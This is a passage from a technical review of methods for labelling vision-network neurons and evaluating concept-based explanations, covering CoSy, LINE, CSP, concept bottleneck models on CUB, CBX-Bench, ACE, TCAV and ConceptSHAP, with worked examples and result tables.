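None of the AUC gaps is reliable. CLIP-Dissect's two wins over DnD are both well within chance, and without them there is no circle. One or two gaps slightly above 2 wouldn't be surprising among nine comparisons, so the only reliable result is DnD's lead over CLIP-Dissect on correlation. INVERT may really be better than CLIP-Dissect on one of MAD and correlation and worse on the other, but confirming this would take more neurons.

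A test that compares the methods neuron by neuron could detect smaller gaps. Zaigrajew and colleagues ran such tests on AUC and MAD, but only between LINE and each baseline. On this network, the tests confirm LINE's lead over all three baselines. LINE's lead over DnD on correlation is less certain, at about 2.0 standard errors.

The circle appears on only one of the six networks. On three others, CLIP-Dissect wins at least two of the three metrics against both INVERT and DnD. But counting metrics favors results on generated pictures, because AUC and MAD both come from the same generated pictures and together outnumber the one metric based on photographs. On the two scene networks, DnD's correlation was more than twice CLIP-Dissect's, but DnD still won fewer metrics.

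The baselines also used different vocabularies than in the 2024 comparison. CLIP-Dissect's list no longer included the class names, and INVERT had to label scene networks with ImageNet's class names, which are mostly objects. On the ResNet-50 trained on scenes, INVERT's AUC had been slightly higher than CLIP-Dissect's in 2024 (0.94 to 0.92), but now it was lower (0.84 to 0.89).

LINE starts from the same ImageNet names as INVERT, so vocabulary matters less in comparing these two. Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested a version of LINE that stops at the initial scoreboard, before the language model proposes any new names. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, this version had a MAD of 4.47, compared with 2.81 for INVERT and 5.28 for full LINE. About two thirds of LINE's lead over INVERT therefore comes from how it chooses among existing names, and the other third comes from the new names.

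### Control photographs that show the concept

Oikarinen and colleagues object that labels based on generated pictures are incomplete by design. If the label is "dog", the 50 generated pictures count as dogs and all control photographs count as something else, although many of those photographs show dogs. They argue that this limits the test to metrics that favour overly specific labels, and they found this bias in AUC and MAD, among others.

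The problem appears with a constructed neuron whose activation is 10 on beagles, 6 on other dogs and 0 on everything else. ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs include 50 beagles and 5,850 other dogs, and one in ten generated "dog" pictures happens to show a beagle.

| Label | AUC | MAD | Correlation if every dog and beagle has a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| beagle | 1.00 | 4.8 | 0.15 |
| dog | 0.89 | 2.9 | 1.00 |

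Both CoSy metrics score "beagle" above "dog", although 99% of the photographs that activate the neuron show other dogs. "Dog" gets a lower AUC because the control set contains thousands of unlabelled dogs, which can activate the neuron as strongly as the generated ones. The AUC for "beagle" is barely reduced, since hardly any control photograph activates the neuron as strongly as a beagle does.

Replacing AUC with IoU wouldn't solve this. If any activation above 0 counts as high, "dog" and "beagle" each have 50 generated pictures with high activation and 5,900 control photographs that count as "neuron only". Both labels then have an IoU of 50/5,950, or 0.008. If the photographs were completely annotated, "dog" would score 1 and "beagle" 0.02. IoU can penalise a label for being too narrow only if someone has recorded which photographs contain the concept.

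Kopf and colleagues tested a simpler version of this concern. They removed the correct class's photographs from the control set and scored the output neurons again. AUC didn't change, and MAD rose only from 6.46 to 6.59 on a ResNet-18 and from 13.1 to 14.7 on a vision transformer. This is reassuring for narrow concepts, since a single class makes up only 0.1% of the control set, but dogs make up almost 12%. Even removing every dog would only raise the AUC of "dog" to 1, the same as "beagle".

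A better reply is to add a test on photographs, such as the SigLIP correlation. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that AUC and MAD correlated only weakly with this measure across the neurons LINE had labelled, so the photograph test provides different information. They also acknowledge that CoSy may favour more specific concepts.

Their comparison of LINE with and without new words suggests that this may affect real labels. Adding the language model's proposals raised MAD on all six networks, but correlation rose on three and fell on the other three (from 0.063 to 0.057 on the ImageNet ResNet-18, for example). Some of the new labels may therefore fit a neuron's strongest activations better but its overall behaviour worse. This is only a hint, because the falls are small compared with the spread between neurons.

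The correlations in the SigLIP test are all tiny. LINE's correlation of 0.081 on the ImageNet ResNet-50 means that SigLIP's estimates account for less than 1% of the variation in activation. Most of the variation may come from things that no short label could capture, or SigLIP's estimates may be inaccurate for some concepts. The test can still rank methods, but ranking first doesn't mean that a method's labels describe the neurons well.

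### Choosing and grading labels with similar pictures

LINE searches with the same image generator that CoSy uses to evaluate it, although LINE's prompt differs and varies the camera angle and lighting. If the generator tends to put a certain background behind weightlifters and a neuron responds to that background, "weightlifting" will score well in both LINE's search and CoSy's evaluation.

When Zaigrajew and colleagues switched LINE to another generator, FLUX, its average AUC over the six networks fell from 0.95 to 0.93 and its MAD from 3.71 to 3.41. LINE still beat the best baseline on both metrics in every network except the ResNet-18 trained on scenes, where CLIP-Dissect had a higher MAD (3.63 compared with 3.51). The shared generator thus explains only a small part of LINE's lead.

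On the correlation test, LINE averaged 0.047 with one generator and 0.046 with the other, both higher than DnD's 0.041. This is good evidence that LINE isn't just exploiting CoSy, but it is only partial, because LINE's lead is much smaller than on CoSy's own metrics and depends on the network. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, for example, LINE's correlation was 0.081 with Stable Diffusion XL but 0.065 with FLUX, slightly below DnD's 0.066.

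In another test, editing the labelled object out of real photographs, a volcano in one and a steam train in another, reduced the activation of the matching neurons to almost zero. This shows that the objects mattered in those pictures, but not whether the neurons also respond to other things. The editing model sometimes left the object in place or changed something else, so someone has to inspect every result.

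### Contrastive Semantic Projection

A method can avoid the shared-generator problem by choosing its labels without generated images. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) use FALCON's idea of comparing strongly activating images with similar ones that do not activate the neuron. They argue that deleting whole concepts, as FALCON does, is too crude because a concept can be partly relevant.

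Their method, CSP, takes the 30 images that activate a neuron most. For each one, x⁺, it finds the most similar image with below-average activation, x⁻. If φ(x) is an image's CLIP embedding, scaled to length 1, CSP computes

v = φ(x⁺) − γ (φ(x⁺) · φ(x⁻)) φ(x⁻)

This subtracts what the two images have in common, with γ between 0 and 1 setting the strength. CSP then adds up the results for all 30 pairs, giving more weight to images with higher activation, and chooses the word whose embedding has the largest dot product with the sum.

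Suppose embeddings had only two parts, one for webs and one for spiders. A picture of a spider on its web is (0.6, 0.8), and a similar picture of a spider without a web is (0, 1). Before the subtraction, "spider" scores higher than "web", 0.8 to 0.6. With γ = 1, the result is (0.6, 0), so "web" scores higher. Bouanani and colleagues report a real case like this. Other methods chose "spider" or "garden spider", while CSP chose "spider web", which activated the neuron much more strongly.

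The subtraction can also go too far. For a neuron that responds to elephants, the similar images showed other animals in the same surroundings. Subtracting them removed so much of the information about animals that CSP chose "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, it chose "African elephant".

Bouanani and colleagues compared CSP with CLIP-Dissect, SemanticLens and Linear Explanations. SemanticLens, which CSP builds on, chooses the word closest to the average embedding of the top images. Linear Explanations, a later method by Oikarinen and Weng, fits a neuron's activations over their full range. All the methods chose from the same list of ImageNet-21k class names, so vocabulary can't explain the differences in their results. The table gives the results for 200 neurons in a ResNet-50. The first metric is the average activation on generated pictures as a percentage of the neuron's maximum on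 photographs. For any one neuron, it ranks labels in the same order as MAD.

| Method | Activation on generated pictures | AUC | Correlation on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSP (γ = 1) | 34.4% | 0.87 | 0.216 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 31.1% | 0.83 | 0.208 |
| Linear Explanations | 31.0% | 0.86 | 0.247 |
| SemanticLens | 28.2% | 0.78 | 0.200 |

CSP ranks first on generated images, while Linear Explanations ranks first on photographs. The same split appears in a ResNet-101 and in two sparse autoencoders, extra networks that re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features. Bouanani and colleagues attribute it to Linear Explanations fitting the full range of activations, which is close to maximising the correlation. CSP starts from the images that activate a neuron most, so it is better suited to finding words that activate the neuron strongly. Which method is better depends on whether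 a user wants to know what activates a neuron most or what its activation means in general.

Their statistics also show the value of comparing methods neuron by neuron. Averaged over the four networks, CSP's lead over Linear Explanations on generated pictures is about 2.8 standard errors if the two sets of scores are treated as independent, but the paired test on the same neurons gave a p-value of about one in a billion. A similar test might show whether some of the gaps between INVERT, CLIP-Dissect and DnD are real.

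The correlations are far higher than in LINE's comparison, even though both comparisons used the same layer of a ResNet-50 and the same SigLIP model. CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.208 here and 0.033 in LINE's comparison. Bouanani and colleagues chose the neurons with the highest average activation, used a different vocabulary and transformed SigLIP's scores before computing the correlation. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap, so the two sets of numbers can't be combined into one ranking.

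Better candidate words helped every method. Bouanani and colleagues showed a vision-language model images that strongly activated a neuron, along with counterparts that activated it little or not at all, and added the model's suggestions to the list. Activation on generated images rose by an average of 10% relative to the original list, compared with 8% when the suggestions were based only on the strongly activating images.

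They also labelled 64 features of a network for skin lesions. They had no suitable image generator for CoSy's metrics, so they relied on correlation alone, using a model trained on dermatology images. With only the eight diagnoses as candidate labels, CSP at full strength came last, with a correlation of 0.12 compared with 0.21 for CLIP-Dissect. The strongly activating images and their counterparts were so similar that the subtraction removed much of the useful information. With γ = 0.5 and extra labels from a vision-language model that had seen both sets of images, CSP had the highest correlation, 0.25 compared with 0.23 for the next best method, but that lead is smaller than its standard error.

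## Bird attributes: whether the concepts ranked highest for a class belong to it

In the comparisons so far, researchers started with a trained neuron and looked for words to describe it. To build a *concept bottleneck model*, designers instead choose a list of concepts first and train one neuron to detect each. The model can use only these neurons to choose a class, so their names serve as an explanation. For a photograph of a goldfinch, the main reasons might be "yellow belly" and "black wing". Such an explanation is misleading if the bird has no black wings, or if the neuron named "black wing" responds to something else.

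### Named neurons for 200 species

Tests of these models mostly use CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, one paid worker marked 312 attributes as present or absent and rated how certain they were of each mark from 1 to 4. The collection also records the positions of 15 body parts.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues considered these marks too noisy to train on, so they took a majority vote within each species. If workers had marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow photograph got the label "black wing". This version of CUB also drops attributes that apply to fewer than ten species, which leaves 112, according to *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023). The resulting labels are *class-level*, meaning that all photographs of a species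 share the same 112 labels.

The first part of the model turns a photograph into 112 activations, u₁ to u₁₁₂. A linear layer then computes a score for each species k:

score_k = b_k + Σ θ_jk u_j, summed over the concepts j

The weight θ_jk links concept j to species k, b_k is a constant, and the model predicts the species with the highest score. In their best version, Koh and colleagues trained both parts together. It misidentified 19.9% of the test photographs, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network, and got about 97% of the concept labels right. A user can overwrite an activation, for instance by setting "black wing" to absent, and see whether the predicted species changes.

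### What class-level labels hide

A photograph of a crow has the label "black wing" even when the wings are out of view. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) also points out that birds of one species can look different depending on sex or age. If 40 photographs of a species show black-headed males and 20 show brown-headed females, the vote gives all 60 the label "black head".

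*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compares the class-level labels with the workers' original marks. The two agree for about 82% of photograph-concept pairs, and for about 84% when only the most certain marks count. Some of the disagreement comes from workers' mistakes, since they sometimes marked body and tail attributes in photographs that show only a head.

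This casts doubt on the 97% concept accuracy. A model that matches the class-level labels for 97% of pairs must disagree with the original marks for at least about 15%. Unless workers' mistakes explain nearly all of that disagreement, the model often predicts attributes that aren't visible. It can do so by recognising the species, because the species determines all 112 labels.

Saralajew and colleagues found direct evidence of such a shortcut. They built a model in which each concept score comes from a single 33-by-33-pixel patch, so they could trace every score to a location in the photograph. With class-level training labels, the patch was close to the correct body part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model often used the head, which is distinctive for a species, to predict attributes of the wings or tail. Training on the original marks lowered the figure for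 head concepts to 59% and raised the figure for body concepts to 46%. However, the patch was close to the correct part for only 8% of tail concepts and 4% of leg concepts, so better labels didn't solve the problem for small parts.

They also tested a *concept embedding model*, a variant that stores a list of numbers for each concept in addition to its score. Blurring the relevant body part changed the predicted species in 19% of these tests, but it lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. The concept scores therefore barely reflected how much the blurred parts affected the model's predictions.

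The concepts alone also can't explain these models' accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the workers' original marks, without the photographs, and the best one identified 37.5% of the birds, while bottleneck models often exceed 70%. The marks are too noisy for 37.5% to be a strict limit, but the gap suggests that the models use much more than the named attributes.

### Adding concepts to a finished network

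An ordinary concept bottleneck model needs concept labels for its training photographs. A *post-hoc* concept bottleneck model avoids this by adding concepts to a network that is already trained:

1. For each concept, collect some pictures that show it and some that don't.
2. Run them through the network and record the activations in its last hidden layer.
3. Find the flat boundary that best separates the two groups. The direction perpendicular to it, c_j, represents the concept.
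4. For any new picture x with hidden activations f(x), compute the concept's activation u_j = c_j · f(x).
5. Train a linear layer to predict the class from these concept activations.

The last layer has the same formula as before, so both versions allow the same ways of ranking concepts for a class.

### One picture, two top concepts

Suppose concept A has a weight of 2.0 for the predicted species and an activation of 0.1 on a photograph, while concept B has a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 0.9. For the species with the second-highest score, A has a weight of 0 and B has a weight of 0.4.

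| Ranking by | A | B | First | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2.0 | 0.5 | A | How much does the species' score rise for each unit of the concept? |
| Activation | 0.1 | 0.9 | B | How strongly does the model detect the concept in this photograph? |
| Weight × activation | 0.20 | 0.45 | B | How much did the concept add to the species' score for this photograph? |
| Difference in weights × activation | 0.20 | 0.09 | A | How much did the concept favour this species over the runner-up? |

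All four rankings describe the same model correctly. Someone who wants to know which concepts the model generally uses to identify a species needs the weights. Weight times activation is better for explaining one prediction, but it counts evidence in favor of B even when that evidence supports the runner-up almost as much. Activation alone gives no information about the species.

Weights are also comparable only when the concepts' activations have similar scales. Multiplying all of A's activations by ten and dividing its weights by ten would leave the model's predictions and A's product of 0.20 unchanged, but A's weight would fall to 0.2 and B would rank first by weight.

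### Global importance

*Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) proposed three metrics for checking highly ranked concepts against CUB's annotations. The paper applied these metrics to one post-hoc model, built on a ResNet-18 with 100 positive and 100 negative pictures per concept. The model identified 59.1% of the birds, compared with 75.4% for the original network.

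Their *concept global importance metric* compares the model's weights with the annotations. For concept j, it is the cosine similarity cos(θ_j, V_j), where θ_j lists the concept's weights for all 200 species and V_j lists the extent to which the annotators consider each species to have the concept.

Two variants replace the weights, one with the concept's average activation for each species and the other with the weight times that average. The same formula can also compare all the concepts of one species. Aysel and colleagues expected scores near 1 for a meaningful model, but most scores were far lower and some were negative.

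However, even sensible weights can score well below 1. Suppose a concept has a weight of 1 for every species that has it and −1 for every other species. The cosine then equals the square root of the share of species with the concept, so a concept that 20 of the 200 species have would score only 0.32. Many published scores lie between 0.2 and 0.5, which isn't evidence of a fault.

The lowest score, for "black eye", is also difficult to interpret. It was −0.63 with weights, 0.82 with average activations and −0.33 with their product. Adding the same number to a concept's weights for all species raises every species' score equally, so it never changes a prediction. But it can change the sign of the cosine, especially for a concept that most species share, as is probably true of black eyes.

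### Existence

The *concept existence metric* is the share of a photograph's l highest-ranked concepts that its annotations list as present:

existence = (number of the top l concepts that are present) / l

These are the averages for the test photographs, in per cent:

| Ranking by | Top concept | Top five | Top concept, correctly identified birds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 39.2 | 37.1 | 48.5 |
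| Activation | 84.3 | 77.2 | 85.4 |
| Weight × activation | 49.3 | 41.2 | 55.4 |

Every row uses the same model and photographs, but changing how the concepts are ranked more than doubles the score. Aysel and colleagues base their conclusions on the ranking by weight times activation, because activation alone doesn't determine the prediction. With that ranking, the top concept is absent from about half of the photographs.

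The 84.3% for activation doesn't necessarily indicate good detection. A model that ranked "black eye" first for every photograph might also score well, without explaining anything about the species. The score of a fixed list of the most common attributes would be a useful baseline.

Another reason the 49.3% may be too harsh is that weights and activations in a post-hoc model can both be negative, which makes their product positive. If "white throat" has a weight of −1.5 and an activation of −0.4, it adds 0.60 to the score. The correct explanation would be "no white throat", but the existence metric counts the concept as an error because the bird doesn't have one. In one of Aysel and colleagues' examples, "white throat" ranks first for an American redstart whose throat is black. This could be a real mistake or the product of two negative numbers. Reporting the sign of each activation would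 show which it is.

Aysel and colleagues note that the metric requires annotations for each photograph, but they use 112 concepts, the same number as in the majority-vote version of CUB, which has one set of labels per class. If they used those class-level labels, the metric measures whether a concept is typical of the species, and a wing hidden in the photograph can count as present.

### Location

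The *concept location metric* measures whether the model detects a concept in the right place. Each concept's heatmap is the sum of the last convolutional layer's activation maps, weighted by the entries of the concept's direction c_j. A concept passes if the brightest part of its heatmap contains the annotated centre of the matching body part. Aysel and colleagues matched 89 of the 112 concepts to 12 body parts and left out general properties such as size.

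The table gives the share of top-ranked concepts that passed, in per cent. The last column is the expected share if the centre of the body part were equally likely to be anywhere in the picture:

| Size of the brightest part | Weight | Activation | Weight × activation | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 of the picture | 10.8 | 14.9 | 13.3 | 8.3 |
| 3/12 | 29.6 | 39.2 | 33.4 | 25.0 |
| 6/12 | 52.3 | 54.5 | 59.0 | 50.0 |

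Ranking by activation does best for the two smaller sizes, and ranking by weight times activation does best for the largest, but every ranking is fairly close to chance. The small lead over chance may only mean that the heatmaps highlight the bird more than the background. Several heatmaps covered a whole bird, and the one for "blue crown" highlighted an area around the leg. Aysel and colleagues caution that their heatmaps aren't part of the post-hoc model's original design and may not locate its concepts accurately.

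### Systematic errors in machine-made labels

Many post-hoc models get their concept labels from a vision-language model rather than from people. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) examines whether the resulting neurons still detect the concepts they are named after.

Class accuracy can't show whether the concepts ranked highest for a class belong to it. When Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concept directions with random ones, accuracy on CUB and three other datasets was only slightly lower than with the same number of real concepts. If the hidden activations vary along only m independent directions, m random mixtures of them are generally enough to reconstruct them, just as m independent equations determine m unknowns. The final layer can then classify pictures as before, whatever concept names the mixtures are given.

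They therefore tested the concepts directly on Elements, a collection of drawn objects with known shapes, colours and textures. Besides training a final layer for each model, they applied a fixed rule that gives the correct one of 36 classes whenever the concepts are correct:

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained layer | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
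| Correct labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct labels, but for very different pictures | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Correct labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained layer learns to use the concept activations whatever they mean, so nearly every fault goes undetected with it. The faults show up with the fixed rule, which did barely better than guessing when the labels came from Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description.

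Random errors do little damage. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, pictures with a concept have an average label of 0.75 and pictures without it 0.25, so a cut-off of 0.5 still separates them. Errors do more harm when they depend on the content of the picture. If a labelling model reports a boat whenever it detects water, the "boat" neuron will learn to detect water. Schmalwasser and colleagues express this as a condition for learning the right concept despite wrong labels:

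average of (machine label − correct label) × f_i(x) = 0, for every hidden neuron i

In the boat example, the average is positive for any hidden neuron that responds to water, because all the false labels are on pictures that activate it.

They propose measuring both the size of the errors and their correlation with the hidden activations. Grounding DINO has the lowest, and therefore best, average correlation of the three labelling models, at 0.142 compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. It also has the highest concept accuracy. Yet it ranks last by a wide margin under the fixed rule. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that it often failed to detect concepts in the drawings. Each object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so a model that marks most concepts as absent will usually be right but will provide little information for classification. It is therefore not safe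 to choose a labelling model by correlation or concept accuracy alone.

On CUB, Schmalwasser and colleagues checked the first 50 concepts and found that the errors of all three labelling models were significantly correlated with the hidden activations. They counted any disagreement with the human annotations as an error. If those annotations were class-level labels, a labelling model that correctly left out a wing that wasn't visible would be counted as wrong. Such cases would depend on the bird's pose, so some of the correlation could come from the annotations.

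### CBX-Bench: a panel of models as judges

These metrics need a list of correct concepts, but many newer bottleneck models generate their own lists, so their concepts don't match. Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026), in *CBX-Bench*, instead had five openly available models that process both images and text rate the explanations. Each judge sees a picture, its correct class, the predicted class and the five concepts with the highest weight times activation. It rates the explanation from 1 to 9, partly on whether the concepts are relevant, varied and sensibly weighted. The benchmark adds up the five ratings and rescales the total to run from 0 to 1:

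score = (sum of the five ratings − 5) / 40

Karadag and colleagues tested whether people agree by showing participants, mostly students, pairs of explanations for the same picture. The study covered three bottleneck models and 100 pictures each from CUB, ImageNet and Places365. Three people judged each of the 900 pairs. All three agreed on 283 pairs, two agreed on 508, and the other 109 had no majority.

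| Pairs compared | Agreement between panel and people | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Majority prefers one explanation | 70.7% | 50% |
| Majority prefers one or calls it a tie | 56.9% | 34.9% |
| All three people prefer the same explanation | 83.3% | 50% |

The panel clearly does better than chance, but the 70.7% is probably somewhat optimistic because Karadag and colleagues compared five single judges and two ways of combining them on three rating scales, then chose the combination that agreed best with these same people. The panel's advantage over a single judge is also uncertain. When people prefer one explanation, a tie between ratings counts as a miss, and a single judge's ratings will tie more often than the summed ratings of five judges. With human ties included, the best single judge agreed with people 57.5% of the time, slightly more than the panel.

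Karadag and colleagues then scored five bottleneck models on CUB and ImageNet:

| Model | Score, CUB | Class accuracy, CUB | Score, ImageNet | Class accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaBM | 0.71 | 76.9% | 0.74 | 75.1% |
| VLG-CBM | 0.59 | 75.8% | 0.55 | 73.2% |
| CBM-Suite | 0.49 | 86.7% | 0.55 | 81.6% |
| LF-CBM | 0.49 | 74.3% | 0.50 | 72.0% |
| V2C-CBM | 0.31 | 83.0% | 0.37 | 84.1% |

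On these two datasets, the most accurate model didn't have the highest explanation score. On ImageNet, V2C-CBM had the highest accuracy and the lowest explanation score. On Places365, where only three models were available, CBM-Suite had the highest accuracy and the highest explanation score, 0.60, while VLG-CBM came last on both, with an explanation score of 0.58. Some of the gaps were tiny, such as CBM-Suite's lead over LF-CBM on CUB, which was 0.005, or 0.2 points out of a possible 45.

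CaBM's lead is large, but the human study included only VLG-CBM, CBM-Suite and LF-CBM, so it didn't test the panel on the highest-scoring model, CaBM, or the lowest, V2C-CBM. CaBM works from written captions of the picture, and judges that process language might favour its concepts for their wording. Three of the benchmark's authors also helped develop CaBM. A human comparison that includes CaBM and V2C-CBM would show whether people agree with the panel's ranking.

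The judges can only assess whether an explanation is plausible, because they don't see the model's hidden activations or what happens when someone changes the picture. A neuron named "yellow belly" that responds to the bird's head could therefore get a high rating whenever the bird has a yellow belly. Karadag and colleagues acknowledge that ranking first doesn't prove an explanation is faithful to the model.

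## Concepts found by clustering and ranked by importance to a class

Unlike the bird models, the second family of methods from the first section doesn't need a list of attributes chosen in advance. These methods rank clusters by their importance to a class. Since the clusters have no names, researchers can't grade them against class names or annotated attributes. Instead, they mostly test whether people recognise the clusters and whether the classifier fails when the top-ranked clusters are removed.

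### ACE: clusters of image segments

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced ACE, which later papers often use as a baseline. To explain a class such as "police van", ACE goes through these steps:

1. Take 50 training photographs of the class and cut each one up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. Small segments tend to show textures, and large ones show parts or whole objects.
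2. Resize each segment to the network's input size, fill the empty area with grey, and record the activations in one of the later layers.
3. Group the segments into 25 clusters with K-means, which assigns each segment to the nearest cluster centre.
4. Keep the 40 segments closest to each centre, and drop clusters that are too small or come from too few photographs.
5. Score each remaining cluster with TCAV and rank the clusters by this score.

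The first step produces about 7,250 segments, and the fourth keeps at most 1,000 of them. This makes the clusters tidier, but the ranking leaves out at least 86% of the segments.

TCAV comes from Been Kim and colleagues' *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). Like a post-hoc bottleneck model, it represents a concept by a direction v in the layer's activations, which it gets from a classifier that separates examples of the concept from other pictures. If h(x) stands for the activations on image x and s for the score of the class, the slope of the score in the concept's direction is

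S(x) = v · ∇s(h(x))

A positive slope means that a small step towards the concept raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this is true:

TCAV = (number of images with S(x) > 0) / (number of images)

The method for computing v seems to matter little. *FastCAV* (2025) replaced the usual classifier with a faster calculation, kept the rest of TCAV and ACE unchanged, and got similar explanations.

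Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes in the Inception-V3 network. Some rankings matched intuition, such as the high importance of the police logo for police vans. Others were more surprising, such as players' jerseys ranking above the ball for "basketball". The researchers inspected 50 training photographs and found a jersey in 48 of them.

To test the ranking, they removed concepts from 1,000 validation images, starting with the most important. Without the top five, the network misclassified more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly before. In the opposite test, adding only the top five restored accuracy to about 80% of its original level. They also pasted segments from a class's top four concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly. These results show that the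 top concepts matter to the network as a group, but they don't test the order within that group.

### Counting signs or averaging slopes

That order can depend on how one summarises the slopes. Suppose a class has ten images and two concepts:

| Concept | Slope on the ten images | TCAV | Mean slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.1 on all ten | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| B | +1.0 on six, −0.1 on four | 0.6 | 0.56 |

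TCAV measures how consistently a concept favours the class, so it counts a slope of 0.0001 as much as a slope of 1. It ranks A first because a step towards A raises the score on every image. The mean measures how strongly a concept favours the class on average, and it ranks B first because a step towards B raises the scores by more than five times as much overall as a step towards A.

The mean, however, depends on the length of v. If A's direction were six times as long, A's mean would be 0.60 and A would rank first, although the concept would be the same. Giving all directions the same length solves this problem. TCAV is unaffected by length because it uses only signs.

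TCAV has a further problem in the last hidden layer, where the class score is a weighted sum of activations. The slope in a given direction is then the same for every image, so each concept has a TCAV score of either 1 or 0. All concepts that favour the class tie for first place, though the mean slope still separates them.

### Completeness and ConceptSHAP

Ten concepts can all have high TCAV scores and still leave most of the network's behaviour unexplained. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore measure how much of the network's accuracy a set of concepts can recover. They compute how closely each part of an image matches each concept, and train a small network to reconstruct the layer's activations from these numbers alone. The rest of the original network then classifies the image as usual. The *completeness*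 of the set is

η = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the original network − chance)

If a network gets 90% of images right, chance is 2% and the concepts allow 80%, completeness is 0.78/0.88, or 0.89.

To divide this score among the concepts, Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. Their version, *ConceptSHAP*, gives concept i the score

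s_i = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] · [η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)], summed over all sets S of the other concepts,

where m is the number of concepts. This is the average gain in completeness from adding the concept, taken over every order in which one could add them all. Suppose "fur" alone has a completeness of 0.6, "grass" alone has 0.5 and both together have 0.9. Fur adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its score is 0.5. Grass adds 0.5 or 0.3 and gets 0.4. The two scores add up to 0.9, the completeness of the pair. For a single class, the same calculation uses only that class's images.

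ConceptSHAP can detect importance that slopes miss. For example, a network might output yes when a picture contains a cross or a circle but not both. Adding a cross raises the output when there is no circle and lowers it when there is one. If circles appear in half the pictures, the cross has a TCAV score of 0.5 and a mean slope of 0, which suggest that it doesn't matter. ConceptSHAP gives each shape 0.5, because the two together determine the answer even though neither alone helps predict it.

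Yeh and colleagues also search for concepts that maximise completeness, with extra terms that keep each concept close to real image patches and different from the others. Their concepts had the highest completeness of all the methods they compared, as one would expect from a method that maximises it. A test on artificial pictures is better evidence. The pictures contained up to 15 shapes, of which only five affected the correct answer. People looked at the patches closest to each discovered concept and named the shape they had in common. Only eight people judged each method, but all eight identified all five relevant shapes with the new one. The average was 3.9 with PCA, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation, and 3.0 with ACE, which often returned the same shape more than once.

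A high ConceptSHAP score doesn't mean a strong effect on the output. Yeh and colleagues show this with a text classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. They found four concepts and then appended five typical phrases for one concept at a time to every review, whose average prediction was 0.516 before the change:

| Concept | Frequent words | ConceptSHAP | Change in average prediction |
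|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful | 0.280 | −0.413 |
| 2 | not, too, even | 0.306 | −0.152 |
| 3 | movies, like, see | 0.174 | +0.078 |
| 4 | excellent, wonderful | 0.141 | +0.162 |

Concept 2 ranks first by ConceptSHAP, but concept 1 has by far the largest effect. Concept 4 moves from last place to second. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 adds to completeness by helping with mildly negative reviews that concept 1 misses, even though each of its phrases has a weaker effect.

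### Extraction and importance as separate steps

ACE and its successors differ in both how they find concepts and how they rank them, so comparing whole methods can't show which step made the difference. For example, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) shows ACE's top concepts for three ImageNet classes alongside those of a newer method, CRAFT. CRAFT's concepts for "church" were a vault, a cross and stained glass, which look more distinct than ACE's, but either the different clustering or the different importance scores could be responsible.

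Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, separate the two steps. They describe extraction as an approximation of a table of activations A, with one row per image:

A ≈ U Vᵀ

Each column of V is a concept, and each row of U lists how much of every concept an image contains. The methods differ in what they allow in these tables:

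- K-means, which ACE uses, allows one concept per row.
- PCA allows any amounts, including negative ones, but requires the concepts to be perpendicular to each other.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which CRAFT uses, allows any mixture as long as no number in U or V is negative.

Suppose "wheel" is (2, 0), "logo" is (0, 2) and a picture with both has the activations (2, 2). NMF can describe the picture exactly as one wheel plus one logo. K-means assigns it to a single cluster, so it captures only one of the two concepts unless there is a separate cluster for the combination.

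Fel and colleagues compared the three on ten ImageNet classes. These are the results for the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50. Lower is better in every column except the second, which gives the share of zeros in U and measures how few concepts the method needs for each image:

| Method | Reconstruction error | Zeros in U | Change between samples | Difference from the overall distribution | Distance from real activations |
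|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

PCA reconstructs activations best, but its concepts change most when extracted again from other images. K-means is the most stable and the least accurate. Fel and colleagues recommend NMF as a compromise, since it lies between the other two or ties with K-means in every column. That is reasonable, but K-means is better for someone who cares mainly about stability.

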